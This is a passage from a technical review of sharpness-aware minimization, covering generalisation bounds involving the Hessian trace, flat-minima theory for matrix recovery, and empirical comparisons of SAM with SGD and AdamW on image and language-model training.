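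Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, give the exact cost of moving to the trained weights. In the bound, the average rise in training loss under noise becomes the rise in training loss minus the rise in new-data loss. For small noise, this difference is

½σ² (trace on the training data − trace on new data)

If SAM lowers both traces by the same amount, the difference does not change. If the trace is larger on new data, as Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest, the difference is negative and the trained weights do better than the perturbed ones.

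Nobody can compute the new-data trace from the training set, so a usable theorem has to limit how far it can differ from the training trace for all the weights under consideration. Lemire Paquin and colleagues do this for smooth losses. The extra terms in their bound shrink in proportion to 1/√n and depend on the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Earlier proofs relied on classification margins, the amounts by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest. If noise moves every output by less than a quarter of the required margin, the trained network cannot do much worse than the perturbed ones. But the bounds in these proofs depend on the number of examples with small margins, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly.

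### A bound that contains the trace

Zhang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning runs supplied most of the trace comparisons above, also proved a bound with the trace in it:

new-data loss ≤ (1 + ε) [ L(w) + √(Cαr²/n) ] + terms of order n^(−3/4)

Here ε is a small positive number, the loss lies between 0 and C, and r is the radius of the region containing all the weights considered. The proof centres the prior at the pretrained model, so r is the furthest that fine-tuning may move the weights. The Hessian must also change at a limited rate within the region.

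The square root comes from the same trade-off as before. One term grows with σ²α and the other with Cr²/(σ²n). At the σ that minimises their sum, both are proportional to √(Cαr²/n).

The quantity α is the largest Hessian trace on any single example, seen or unseen, for any weights in the region. Zhang and colleagues call their bound non-vacuous because it matches the scale of observed gaps when they insert measured traces. For CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images and C = 1, the root is then 0.30r for SGD and 0.23r for SAM. For the retina scans, with only 1,396 images, it is 4.5r and 3.3r. With r = 1, the bound would therefore be informative for CIFAR-10 but vacuous for the retina scans.

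But the measured traces are averages over the training examples at the final weights, and α can be far larger. Because α is also the same for every network in the region, two networks with equal training loss get the same guarantee, even if one has a much lower trace. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can be used to compare training methods only after someone has measured the Hessians. The measurements are informative in themselves. Besides the seven ResNet comparisons given earlier, they include three tasks with transformers, in which SAM's trace was 15% to 35% below SGD's.

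### Why flatness alone is not enough

The bound of Zhang and colleagues contains the product of a trace and a squared distance, which partly answers the objection about rescaling. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that rescaling the weights often reduces sharpness only by increasing their norm. For example, doubling the weights before a normalisation layer divides their part of the trace by four and multiplies their squared length by four, so the product of the two stays the same. In the model with two weights, however, the trace and the squared length are both a² + b², and their product rises from 4 at (1, 1) to about 10,000 at (10, 0.1) although the function is the same.

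Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested how well sharpness and complexity together explain the generalisation gaps of trained networks, using four measures of each. For each of the sixteen pairs of measures, they counted how often a network that scored lower than another on both had the larger gap. Suitable pairs explained the gaps well in many settings, but not all.

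Sharpness measured over larger perturbations often explained much more about generalisation than the Hessian at the trained weights, which sometimes failed to explain it. The size of the perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. This agrees with the PAC-Bayes bound, which contains the average rise in loss for a particular perturbation scale σ. The trace describes that rise only when σ is small.

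No general theorem can guarantee good performance from flatness alone. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) studied smooth convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks. They constructed cases in which a flat minimum of the training loss has a high loss on new data however large the training set is, while sharp minima generalise as well as possible. In this setting, SAM can also converge to a sharp minimum that generalises badly. Two-layer ReLU networks provide further counterexamples.

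### A stability bound without curvature

Stability bounds compare the weights learned from the full training set with the weights learned when the same training procedure is run with one example removed. If the two sets of weights are close, the network depends little on any one example, so its loss on new examples must be close to its training loss.

In *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, Sun and Lin (2026) applied this idea to SAM. They studied two-class problems and networks with one wide hidden layer, smooth activations and a fixed output layer. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to weights that fit the training data almost perfectly. For full-batch SAM with T updates, they proved that the expected generalisation gap is at most of order

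D²/n + 1/T

For data that such a network can separate with a margin using weights close to its starting point, D grows only logarithmically as the required training loss falls. Setting T proportional to n then gives a gap of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the bound in Foret and colleagues' theorem, this bound does not grow with the number of weights. It requires a wide network, because the loss becomes nearly convex as the hidden layer widens, which keeps the two runs close together.

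The bound contains neither the trace nor the top eigenvalue of the Hessian at the trained weights. An intermediate step shows that the gap is at most of order D²/n + ηρT. This limit grows with the radius ρ, so plain gradient descent, with ρ = 0, has the best guarantee.

Sun and Lin require ρ to be at most 1/(ηT²) so that the second term becomes 1/T. For η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the largest permitted radius is 0.00001. At that radius, the drift along the set of minimisers needs on the order of 1/(ηρ²) = 100 billion updates, so the run ends long before the curvature can change.

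SAM's faster effects are also negligible. If K is the largest curvature, the gradient at the perturbed point differs from the ordinary gradient by at most Kρ. Over the whole run, these differences directly shift the weights by at most ηKρT, which is 0.001 for K = 1. The theorem therefore covers SAM only when it behaves almost exactly like gradient descent.

The single-example version allows a larger radius, up to D/T, but requires a learning rate of at most 1/(4KT). With D = 10, K = 1 and T = 1,000, the drift covers at most 0.000025 of the time scale on which the trace changes. Sun and Lin show that SAM can generalise well but do not identify flatness as the reason. They say their bounds do not fully explain why SAM often beats SGD.

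### Lower bias with the same Hessian

*On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Behdin and Mazumder, 2023) compares SAM with gradient descent. It splits the expected error into squared bias, which comes from not yet having learned the true pattern, and variance, which comes from fitting noise in the labels. The analysis covers full-batch, unnormalised SAM with a squared loss, on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The proof assumes that no unit switches on or off for any training example during the run.

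Under this assumption the outputs are linear in the weights, and each direction of curvature d evolves separately. After t updates, the fraction of the initial error left in that direction is

- gradient descent: (1 − ηd)^t
- unnormalised SAM: (1 − ηd − ηρd²)^t

SAM learns every direction faster than gradient descent, so it has lower bias, but it also fits label noise faster and has higher variance. With d = 1, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, gradient descent leaves 35% of the initial error after ten updates and SAM leaves 20%. The squared bias falls to 12% of its starting value for gradient descent and 4% for SAM, while the variance reaches 42% of the label-noise variance for gradient descent and 65% for SAM. SAM has the lower total error if the initial squared error exceeds about 2.7 times the noise variance. Behdin and Mazumder prove more generally that SAM has lower error when the noise is modest,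 training is short enough, and the learning rate and radius meet certain conditions.

The outputs are linear in the weights, so the Hessian is constant and SAM and gradient descent have the same trace throughout. Low curvature therefore plays no part in this result. Behdin and Mazumder also prove that SAM's solutions can be less sharp, but they measure sharpness as the rise in loss over a finite distance, which depends on the gradient as well as the curvature. SAM's solutions are less sharp by this measure because they are closer to the minimum. In a single direction, SAM's advantage is equivalent to running gradient descent for about 15 updates instead of 10.

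They also analysed a kernel model whose loss curves downwards in some directions. The error of gradient descent grows without limit in this model, while SAM's stays bounded if the radius exceeds 1/|d| for each negative curvature d. This is because the right answer, apart from label noise, is a saddle point, and SAM moves towards it while gradient descent moves away. Both analyses measure error at the training inputs with noise-free labels, so neither covers performance on new inputs.

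### Where the flattest fit recovers the truth

In some models, the solution with the lowest Hessian trace is provably the right one. The simplest such model is low-rank matrix recovery, where the task is to find an unknown matrix M from n measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The estimate is a product LRᵀ, and L and R are trained on the squared error. With fewer measurements than entries, many different products fit the measurements perfectly.

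*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) starts with the case where the training data contain every entry of a square matrix. At a perfect fit, the Hessian trace is proportional to ‖L‖² + ‖R‖², the sum of the squared weights in the factors L and R. Among pairs with the same product, the smallest value of this sum is twice the nuclear norm of the product. Minimising the trace therefore means balancing L and R and, if the data allow more than one product, choosing one with a small nuclear norm. Because the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, minimising it tends to set many of them to zero, which gives a low-rank matrix.

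A 2×2 matrix with one missing entry shows the effect. Suppose the three known entries are all 1 and the bottom-right entry x is unknown. The model can fit the data with any x, so the training loss cannot determine it. The table gives the lowest trace over all L and R with the given product, where the loss is the average of the half squared errors.

| x | Rank | Nuclear norm | Lowest Hessian trace | Sum of squared entries |
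|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.31 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 7 |

Minimising the trace gives x = 1, the only value for which the matrix has rank one, whereas a preference for small entries would give x = 0. The flattest fit is therefore exactly right if the true matrix has rank one and wrong if the true entry is 0. Moving along the set of minimisers changes the predictions here, unlike in the model with two weights, so lowering the trace can affect the error on new data.

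Ding and colleagues proved that, for measurements with random normal weights, the flattest fit recovers M exactly, with high probability, from a number of measurements proportional to M's rank times its larger dimension. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank 5, which has a million entries, this product is 5,000. The result holds even if L and R have many more columns than M's rank. For rectangular matrices, the proof rescales the parts of the trace that belong to L and R.

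The result extends to networks with one hidden layer of squaring units and fixed output weights, where the number of examples needed grows with the number of units in the true network times the input dimension. When entries are missing at random, the paper proves only approximate recovery, although its experiments suggest that recovery is exact.

*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* studies products of more than two matrices. It proves that if the measurements preserve the squared size of every rank-one matrix to within a relative error δ, the flattest fit has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the lowest possible, or at most 22% above the minimum for δ = 0.1. The guarantee holds at any depth above one and does not depend on the width of the hidden layers. Recovery is approximate, but the error falls as the number of measurements grows. By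 contrast, the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries needs almost as many measurements as the matrix has entries. For a 100×100 matrix and 1,000 measurements, its expected error is 90% of the matrix's squared size.

The preference for low rank depends on how the model uses its weights. The same paper describes a result that for deep products of diagonal matrices, the preference for simple solutions weakens with depth and eventually disappears. It remains with full matrices because the trace also includes curvature along the off-diagonal weights, even where those weights are zero. So a low trace does not always indicate a simple solution, even among linear models.

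Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a 100×100 matrix of rank 5. Gradient descent from a large random start fitted the measurements but predicted new ones poorly. Adding random noise to the weights during training, which penalises the trace, gave a lower error on new measurements. They did not run SAM in this test. Each measurement has a single output and a squared loss, as the theorem about single-example SAM (1-SAM) requires, so 1-SAM should also drift towards low-rank fits. But the recovery guarantees apply to perfect fits with the lowest possible trace, and the drift may stop at a local minimum of the trace.

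## How much SAM improves test performance

The bounds do not predict how much accuracy SAM adds to a real network, so it has to be measured. Published differences range from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of nine, both on CIFAR-10 with 80% wrong labels. SAM helps some networks much more than others, but part of the range comes from differences in how researchers set up the comparison.

### What a fair comparison requires

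A SAM update computes two gradients, so a comparison at equal epochs gives SAM twice the computation. Foret and colleagues trained their CIFAR baselines for both the standard number of epochs and twice that number, and reported the better result. This is fairer to the baseline than reporting only the longer run, which can overfit and perform worse.

SAM also has an extra setting, the radius ρ. Trying six radii and reporting the best test accuracy tends to overstate SAM's benefit. Even if the radius had no effect and accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of six runs would be about 0.25 points above the average run. Foret and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing ρ on a validation set. The baseline needs tuning as well, and they chose its learning rate and weight decay first. They then kept the same values for SAM, which if anything favours the baseline.

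Confirming a small gain also takes several runs with different random seeds. With the same standard deviation of 0.2 points and three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.16 points, so a gain of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Foret and colleagues used five runs, which reduces the standard error to 0.13.

### The original results on images

The table gives the test errors, in per cent, that Foret and colleagues reported in 2020. "Basic" augmentation means flips and small shifts, and AutoAugment is a stronger set of image changes. ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the layers' outputs during training to prevent overfitting.

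| Network | Augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 200 epochs | Basic | 3.5 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| WideResNet, 200 epochs | AutoAugment | 2.3 | 2.1 | 15.8 | 13.6 |
| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs | Basic | 3.5 | 2.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs | AutoAugment | 2.2 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| PyramidNet | Basic | 4.0 | 2.7 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
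| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | Basic | 2.5 | 2.1 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | AutoAugment | 1.6 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

SAM had the lower error in every row of the table, but the size of the gain depends on what else prevents overfitting. For PyramidNet on CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, the gain is 5.1 points. ShakeDrop reduces it to 1.2, and ShakeDrop with AutoAugment to 0.3. The benefits of SAM and these methods therefore overlap, but only partly, because AutoAugment hardly changed SAM's gain for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs (2.3 points without it and 2.2 with it). Outside the table, one heavily regularised network had a slightly higher error on photographs of house numbers with SAM (1.07%) than without it (1.03%).

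The best-known ImageNet result is for ResNet-152, whose error fell from 20.3% with 200 epochs of SGD to 18.4% with 400 epochs of SAM. Each SAM epoch needs twice as many gradients as an SGD epoch, so the SAM run used four times as many in total. For a fairer comparison from the same experiments, the next table shows the best SGD result within each computation budget alongside the SAM run that uses the whole budget.

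| Network | Budget in SGD epochs | SGD error | SAM error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 22.3% | 22.5% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 200 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% | 0.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 400 | 20.9% | 19.4% | 1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 400 | 20.3% | 18.5% | 1.8 |

At equal computation, SAM's advantage over SGD grows with network size and training length. SAM has no advantage with the smallest network and the smaller budget. Longer training favours SAM mainly because SGD soon stops benefiting from more epochs. Going from 200 to 400 epochs left SGD's error at 22.3% for ResNet-50 and raised it from 20.9% to 22.3% for ResNet-101, while SAM's error kept falling for all three networks.

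SAM also lowered the error when Foret and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on nine datasets, but the error was often already low. With their largest network, the error fell from 0.34% to 0.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.8% to 11.4% on ImageNet.

### Later results on the same datasets

In their 2025 study of m-sharpness, Luo and colleagues repeated several of these comparisons with three runs each. When training from scratch on CIFAR, they ran SGD for 400 epochs and SAM for 200. They do not mention extra epochs for SGD on ImageNet or in fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

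| Network | Data | SGD | SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.62 | 95.99 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 78.91 | 78.90 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.64 | 96.06 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 79.55 | 80.31 | 0.76 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 96.47 | 96.91 | 0.44 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 81.55 | 83.25 | 1.70 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.67 | 77.16 | 0.49 |
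| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | 88.71 | 89.63 | 0.92 |

These results mostly agree with the original ones. The WideResNet gains 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.3 in the 2020 study. ResNet-50 gains 0.5 points on ImageNet after 90 epochs, compared with 0.4 in the original study when both methods ran for 100 epochs. The larger networks again benefit more on CIFAR-100. The runs vary enough that ResNet-18's true gain on CIFAR-100 could still be up to about half a point.

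Better settings for SGD can improve test accuracy more than switching to SAM. In the Eigen-SAM experiments, SAM raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.8 points to 77.4%, which is still below the 78.9% that SGD reached in the table above.

The number of examples that share an uphill step also differs between the studies. Foret and colleagues split CIFAR batches of 256 across eight processors, so each step used 32 examples, while Luo and colleagues used 128. Judging by Luo and colleagues' tests with smaller groups, this difference alone could change the CIFAR-100 result by about one percentage point.

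### Training on wrong labels

The largest reported gains come from CIFAR-10 training sets with randomly changed labels. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Wrong labels | SGD, Foret and colleagues | SAM, Foret and colleagues | SGD, Luo and colleagues | SAM, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
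| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% | 46.5% | 37.7% |

In the original study, SAM also did better than Mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images and their labels and computes only one gradient per step, unlike SAM. With 80% of labels wrong, Mixup reached 70.2% test accuracy, and MentorMix, a more complicated method designed for wrong labels, reached 81.0%.

The two studies disagree completely at 80%, where SAM gains 52 points in one and loses nine in the other. Several differences in set-up could contribute:

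- **Radius.** Foret and colleagues chose ρ on correctly labelled validation images. They used 0.1 for most noise levels but 0.05 at 80%, where training was less stable. Luo and colleagues used 0.05 in their other CIFAR-10 runs and give no separate value for this test.
- **Examples per uphill step.** This was probably 32 in the first study and 128 in the second.
- **Network.** The first study used ResNet-32 and the second ResNet-18, and a radius that suits one network need not suit the other.
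- **Baseline training.** SGD did far better in the second study, by 28 points at 60% wrong labels, so SAM had less to improve.

The reversal at 80% noise is most likely due to the radius. In the earlier radius table, ρ = 0.05 was the best value at this noise level, and the next smaller and larger values both raised the error by at least 35 points. A modest change in the effective radius could therefore turn a large gain into a loss. Luo and colleagues' results at 80% also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points for SAM. Reweighted SAM reached 53.2% at the same noise level.

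However, the radius cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies. With 60% of labels wrong, the original study's network reached only about 53% accuracy with ρ = 0.05, whereas Luo and colleagues reached 78.8% with SAM and nearly as much with SGD. In the original study, SGD's accuracy stayed close to the share of correct training labels, as expected if the network memorised the wrong labels. In the later study, it stayed far above that share, so something other than SAM was already limiting memorisation.

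A badly labelled dataset may have no correctly labelled validation images for choosing ρ, but a validation set with the same kind of errors can still rule out bad values. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset change to a random other class, a network with true accuracy A matches the noisy labels on a fraction 0.089 + 0.111A of the images. True accuracies of 77.9% and 26.2% then appear as 17.5% and 11.8%. With 5,000 validation images, the standard error is about half a point, which is small enough to tell these two apart but too large to choose between two good values of ρ. Real labelling errors are rarely this random, so a small set of carefully checked labels is safer.

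### Vision transformers and other architectures

Convolutional networks, including ResNets, build in useful assumptions about images, for example by applying the same filter at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them from data. An MLP-Mixer does the same with fully connected layers. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained all three kinds from scratch on ImageNet with basic augmentation.

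| Network | Accuracy without SAM | Accuracy with SAM | Training loss without SAM | Training loss with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 74.6% | 79.9% | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| MLP-Mixer (Mixer-B/16) | 66.4% | 77.4% | 0.45 | 0.97 |

The networks with the lowest training loss had the worst test accuracy, a clear sign of overfitting. SAM helped these networks most. With SAM, the vision transformer overtook the ResNet. A hybrid in which a ResNet first processes the image gained 2.7 points, about half as much as the pure transformer. The gain grew with model size, from 4.1 points for a small Mixer to 11.0 for the one in the table. The gains were larger on images with added blur, noise and other damage, at 9.9 points for the transformer and 15.0 for the Mixer.

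Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout first and changed nothing else when they added SAM, so the SAM runs probably used about twice the computation. Longer training alone probably wouldn't add 11 points for a network that already overfits. Stronger augmentation or pretraining on more images might provide much of that gain, and most vision transformers are trained with one or the other. These gains show what SAM can do when data are scarce and little else prevents overfitting.

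*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) covers a wider range of tasks in vision, language and graph data, with at least three seeds per setting and five candidate values of ρ. It compares SAM with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training to produce the final model, and with a combination of the two. It notes that earlier papers had hardly ever tested the two methods on the same tasks, and that both methods are very sensitive to their extra settings.

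Any test of whether SAM is worth the extra computation should include weight averaging, which, unlike SAM, doesn't need a second gradient at each step. In Ratchatorn and Tanaka's experiments with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, averaging alone beat SAM by about two points. If averaging gives the same gain with almost no extra computation, SAM can be a poor choice even when it beats ordinary training.

### Fine-tuning language models

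In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of the language model T5, from 77 million to 3 billion weights. To save time, they computed the uphill step from a quarter of each batch of 128 examples and the second gradient from the whole batch. This made SAM about 25% slower than ordinary training, rather than 100% slower.

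SAM improved the average score at every model size on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 points on GLUE and from 0.3 to 3.2 on SuperGLUE. These averages are less certain than they look, because Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment only once and reported the best checkpoint separately for each task and measure. Some of the tasks are also tiny. The 250-million-weight model's largest gain on a SuperGLUE task, from 71 to 78, was on one with 100 validation questions, so it amounts to seven more correct answers. On the same task, SAM lowered the smallest model's score from 67 to 61.

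The results on question answering from memory are stronger evidence. Bahri and colleagues reused the radius they had chosen on SuperGLUE. They tested three question sets at four model sizes, and SAM raised the share of exactly correct answers in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The share rose in all twelve again when they trained a separate model for each question set. SAM also kept its advantage when they cut the training data to between 2% and 80% of its full size, and the relative gain was often largest at around 20%.

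Luo and colleagues found no such benefit with DistilBERT, a small language model, on GLUE. The average score was 0.804 with AdamW (a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately) and 0.800 with SAM. SAM was better on three of the eight tasks, worse on four and equal on one. Most of the deficit came from two small tasks, and on one of them the difference of 0.018 corresponds to about five validation examples. The lower average is therefore no good reason to think SAM is harmful, but it also shows no gain from computing the second gradient.

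Luo and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 for every task, whereas Bahri and colleagues found 0.15 better for all but the smallest T5 model. Xie and colleagues needed values as low as 0.005 for some tasks with BERT. A radius from one language model is a poor guide for another, so a small search on validation data is worth the time.

### Pretraining language models

In pretraining, unlike in the cases so far, the model usually sees each piece of text only once. It therefore can't overfit by repeating examples, and SAM has less to correct. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) found that plain SAM gave a higher loss on new text than AdamW after the same number of steps, despite using twice the computation. The smallest radius tested, 0.1, was usually the best, and the loss rose quickly as the radius increased.

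Their explanation starts from the chain rule. Let J(w) be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and r(w) the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For cross-entropy, r is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. At the perturbed weights w̃, the three gradients are

- ordinary training: J(w)ᵀ r(w)
- SAM: J(w̃)ᵀ r(w̃)
- functional SAM: J(w̃)ᵀ r(w)

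SAM's gradient differs from the ordinary one in r, which describes how the loss responds to the outputs, and in J, which describes how the outputs respond to the weights. Singh and colleagues call the change in r the logit path and the change in J the functional path. The logit path can lower sharpness by making predictions more confident, whether or not they are right, because cross-entropy flattens out at confident predictions. Functional SAM removes this path by using r from the original weights. It takes the same compute as SAM and needs only a few changed lines of code.

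Singh and colleagues measured both parts during training. In vision transformers, the two parts soon became similar in size. In language models, the logit part was far larger after the first few steps, and the two parts tended to point in opposing directions. The number of possible outputs does not seem to explain this difference in relative size, because the two parts were also similar in size in vision models trained on image datasets with many thousands of classes.

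In the earlier model with two weights, output ab and target 1, the error at (2, 1) is 1, and an uphill step of length 0.1 raises it to 1.23. SAM multiplies the output's gradient at the perturbed point by 1.23, while functional SAM multiplies the same gradient by the original error, 1. Near a perfect fit, the original error approaches zero, and so does the whole functional SAM update. Functional SAM therefore lacks the slow drift along the set of minimisers that lowers the trace in the theorem about single-example SAM. This hardly matters in language pretraining, which never comes close to a perfect fit.

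Singh and colleagues got the best results when they also scaled the uphill step for each weight the way AdamW scales its updates. They call this preconditioning. The table gives the loss on new text when the amount of training text grows with model size.

| Weights | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned functional SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
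| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | failed | failed | 2.61 |

The failures at 1.2 billion weights were numerical. In a shorter training schedule, raising the radius gradually prevented them. SAM then matched AdamW's loss of 3.08, and the functional version reached 3.05. The differences are small but reliable, since losses from repeated runs vary only in about the fourth decimal place.

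However, all these comparisons are at equal steps, so each version of SAM used about twice as much computation as AdamW. The two training schedules give a rough idea of what AdamW could do with that much computation. For the model with 118 million weights, the longer schedule has about twice as much text as the shorter one, and AdamW's loss fell from 3.28 to 3.12. Preconditioned functional SAM reached only 3.25 on the shorter schedule. Functional SAM corrects a real fault in SAM, but it is still a poor use of computation for lowering pretraining loss unless new text has run out.

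### Forgetting after pretraining

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after pretraining or store its weights at lower precision, so a low pretraining loss is not their only goal. Both steps change the weights by some displacement Δ. Near the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so the pretraining loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Low curvature along Δ therefore limits this rise, whether or not it improves generalisation to new data.

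*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* compares SAM with AdamW for pretraining models with 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens (pieces of words). SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or slightly worse. But after two models with 60 million weights, one pretrained each way, had learned to write code equally well, loss on the original text had risen by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. SAM also kept its advantage when the models had the same pretraining loss, so stopping pretraining early would not fully explain its effect.

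Training longer with AdamW would probably not close this gap, because AdamW's models became more fragile the longer they trained, and SAM's advantage grew with the amount of training text. For pretraining loss, by contrast, longer training is the better use of extra computation.

The largest test used SAM to train a model with a billion weights on 50 billion more tokens after it had already trained on 4 trillion. This adds a little over 1% to the total computation. The average score on a set of standard tests was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it. After fine-tuning, SAM reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 31% and 22% on two mathematics datasets and by 35% on a dataset of instructions. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement after fine-tuning on music data, although an earlier passage claims a benefit on all four datasets. The SAM model also lost 40% less performance when its weights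 were stored in four bits.

In the same experiments, a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting, without SAM's second gradient computation at each step. The AdamW baseline used the learning rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so a baseline tuned to limit forgetting would be a harder test for SAM.

Researchers have also applied SAM to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. The aim is to make the removal harder to reverse through later fine-tuning.

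### When SAM is worth its cost

SAM is most likely to help when a large network trains for many epochs on a limited dataset and further epochs of SGD no longer improve it. One way to check this is to double the length of the baseline run. If the test error still falls, more ordinary training may be a better use of the time. If it stays level or rises, SAM is worth trying, ideally alongside weight averaging and stronger augmentation.

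The extra computation that SAM requires could instead be used to train a larger network. On ImageNet, Foret and colleagues reached an error of 22.5% with ResNet-50 after 100 epochs of SAM, and 21.2% with ResNet-101 after 100 epochs of SGD. ResNet-101 takes only about 1.6 times as long per image as ResNet-50, going by the speeds that Chen and colleagues list, while SAM roughly doubles the training time per epoch. The larger network was therefore faster to train and more accurate. SAM is more useful when the finished network has to stay small. After 400 epochs of SAM, ResNet-50 matched the best SGD result for ResNet-101, at 20.9%. This took roughly 2.5 times as much computation as training ResNet-101, but the smaller network processes each image faster.

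SAM normally doubles the computation needed for training, but using it only for the last few epochs, or computing the uphill step from a quarter of the batch, can reduce the extra computation to between a few per cent and 25 per cent. A gain of half a point may then be worthwhile for a model that many people will use. Choosing the radius ρ can take more computation than SAM itself, since six full runs use twelve times the computation of one SGD run. A sensible first trial is therefore a single run with ρ = 0.05 for images, or a short search on validation data for language models, with the uphill step computed separately for small groups of examples if several processors are available.

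For language pretraining on fresh text, the evidence favours AdamW if low loss is the only aim. A short final phase of SAM makes more sense for a model that will later be fine-tuned or compressed, after checking that a higher learning rate does not give the same protection without the extra compute.

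## Whether the lower trace causes the improvement

SAM lowered the Hessian trace in every direct comparison with SGD described so far, and it often reduces test error. These results do not show that the lower trace causes the improvement. SAM changes every training update, so the final network differs from one trained with SGD in many ways, any of which could explain the lower test error.

Useful evidence must come from cases where the trace or the test error could change without the other. If the lower trace causes the improvement, other methods that lower it should also improve accuracy, and a version of SAM that lowers it less should improve accuracy less. Networks with the lowest possible trace should also do well on new data.

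The main argument for a causal link is that single-example SAM is the version that provably reduces the trace, and accuracy on image tasks usually rises as fewer examples share an uphill step. But smaller groups also strengthen the penalty on gradient noise while the network is still fitting the data, which could help for reasons unrelated to the curvature at the end of training. A proper test would measure both the trace and the test error at each group size.

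### Penalising the trace directly

The noise method of Zhang and colleagues comes close to a direct test of whether a lower trace improves generalisation, because it penalises the trace by averaging the gradients at w + U and w − U for random noise U. The noise has to be large because the loss is nearly flat along most random directions. A standard deviation of 0.01 on each of ResNet-34's 21 million weights moves the weight vector by about 46, which is about 900 times the largest radius Zhang and colleagues tried for SAM.

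The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the six fine-tuning tasks, with the noise method's trace relative to SAM's.

| Data | SGD | SAM | Unnormalised SAM | Two-sided noise | Trace, noise against SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 97.6 | −29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 84.9 | −43% |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 63.2 | −18% |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 78.1 | −10% |
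| Indoor scenes | 76.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 78.2 | −13% |
| Retina scans | 62.2 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 67.0 | −29% |

The noise method had a lower trace and higher accuracy than SAM on all six datasets, with an average accuracy gain of 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues state that the method lowers the trace by 15.8% and the top eigenvalue by 9.7%, but they don't name a baseline. The 15.8% figure matches a comparison with the rival method that had the lowest trace on each dataset. Compared with SAM alone, the trace is 23.8% lower on average.

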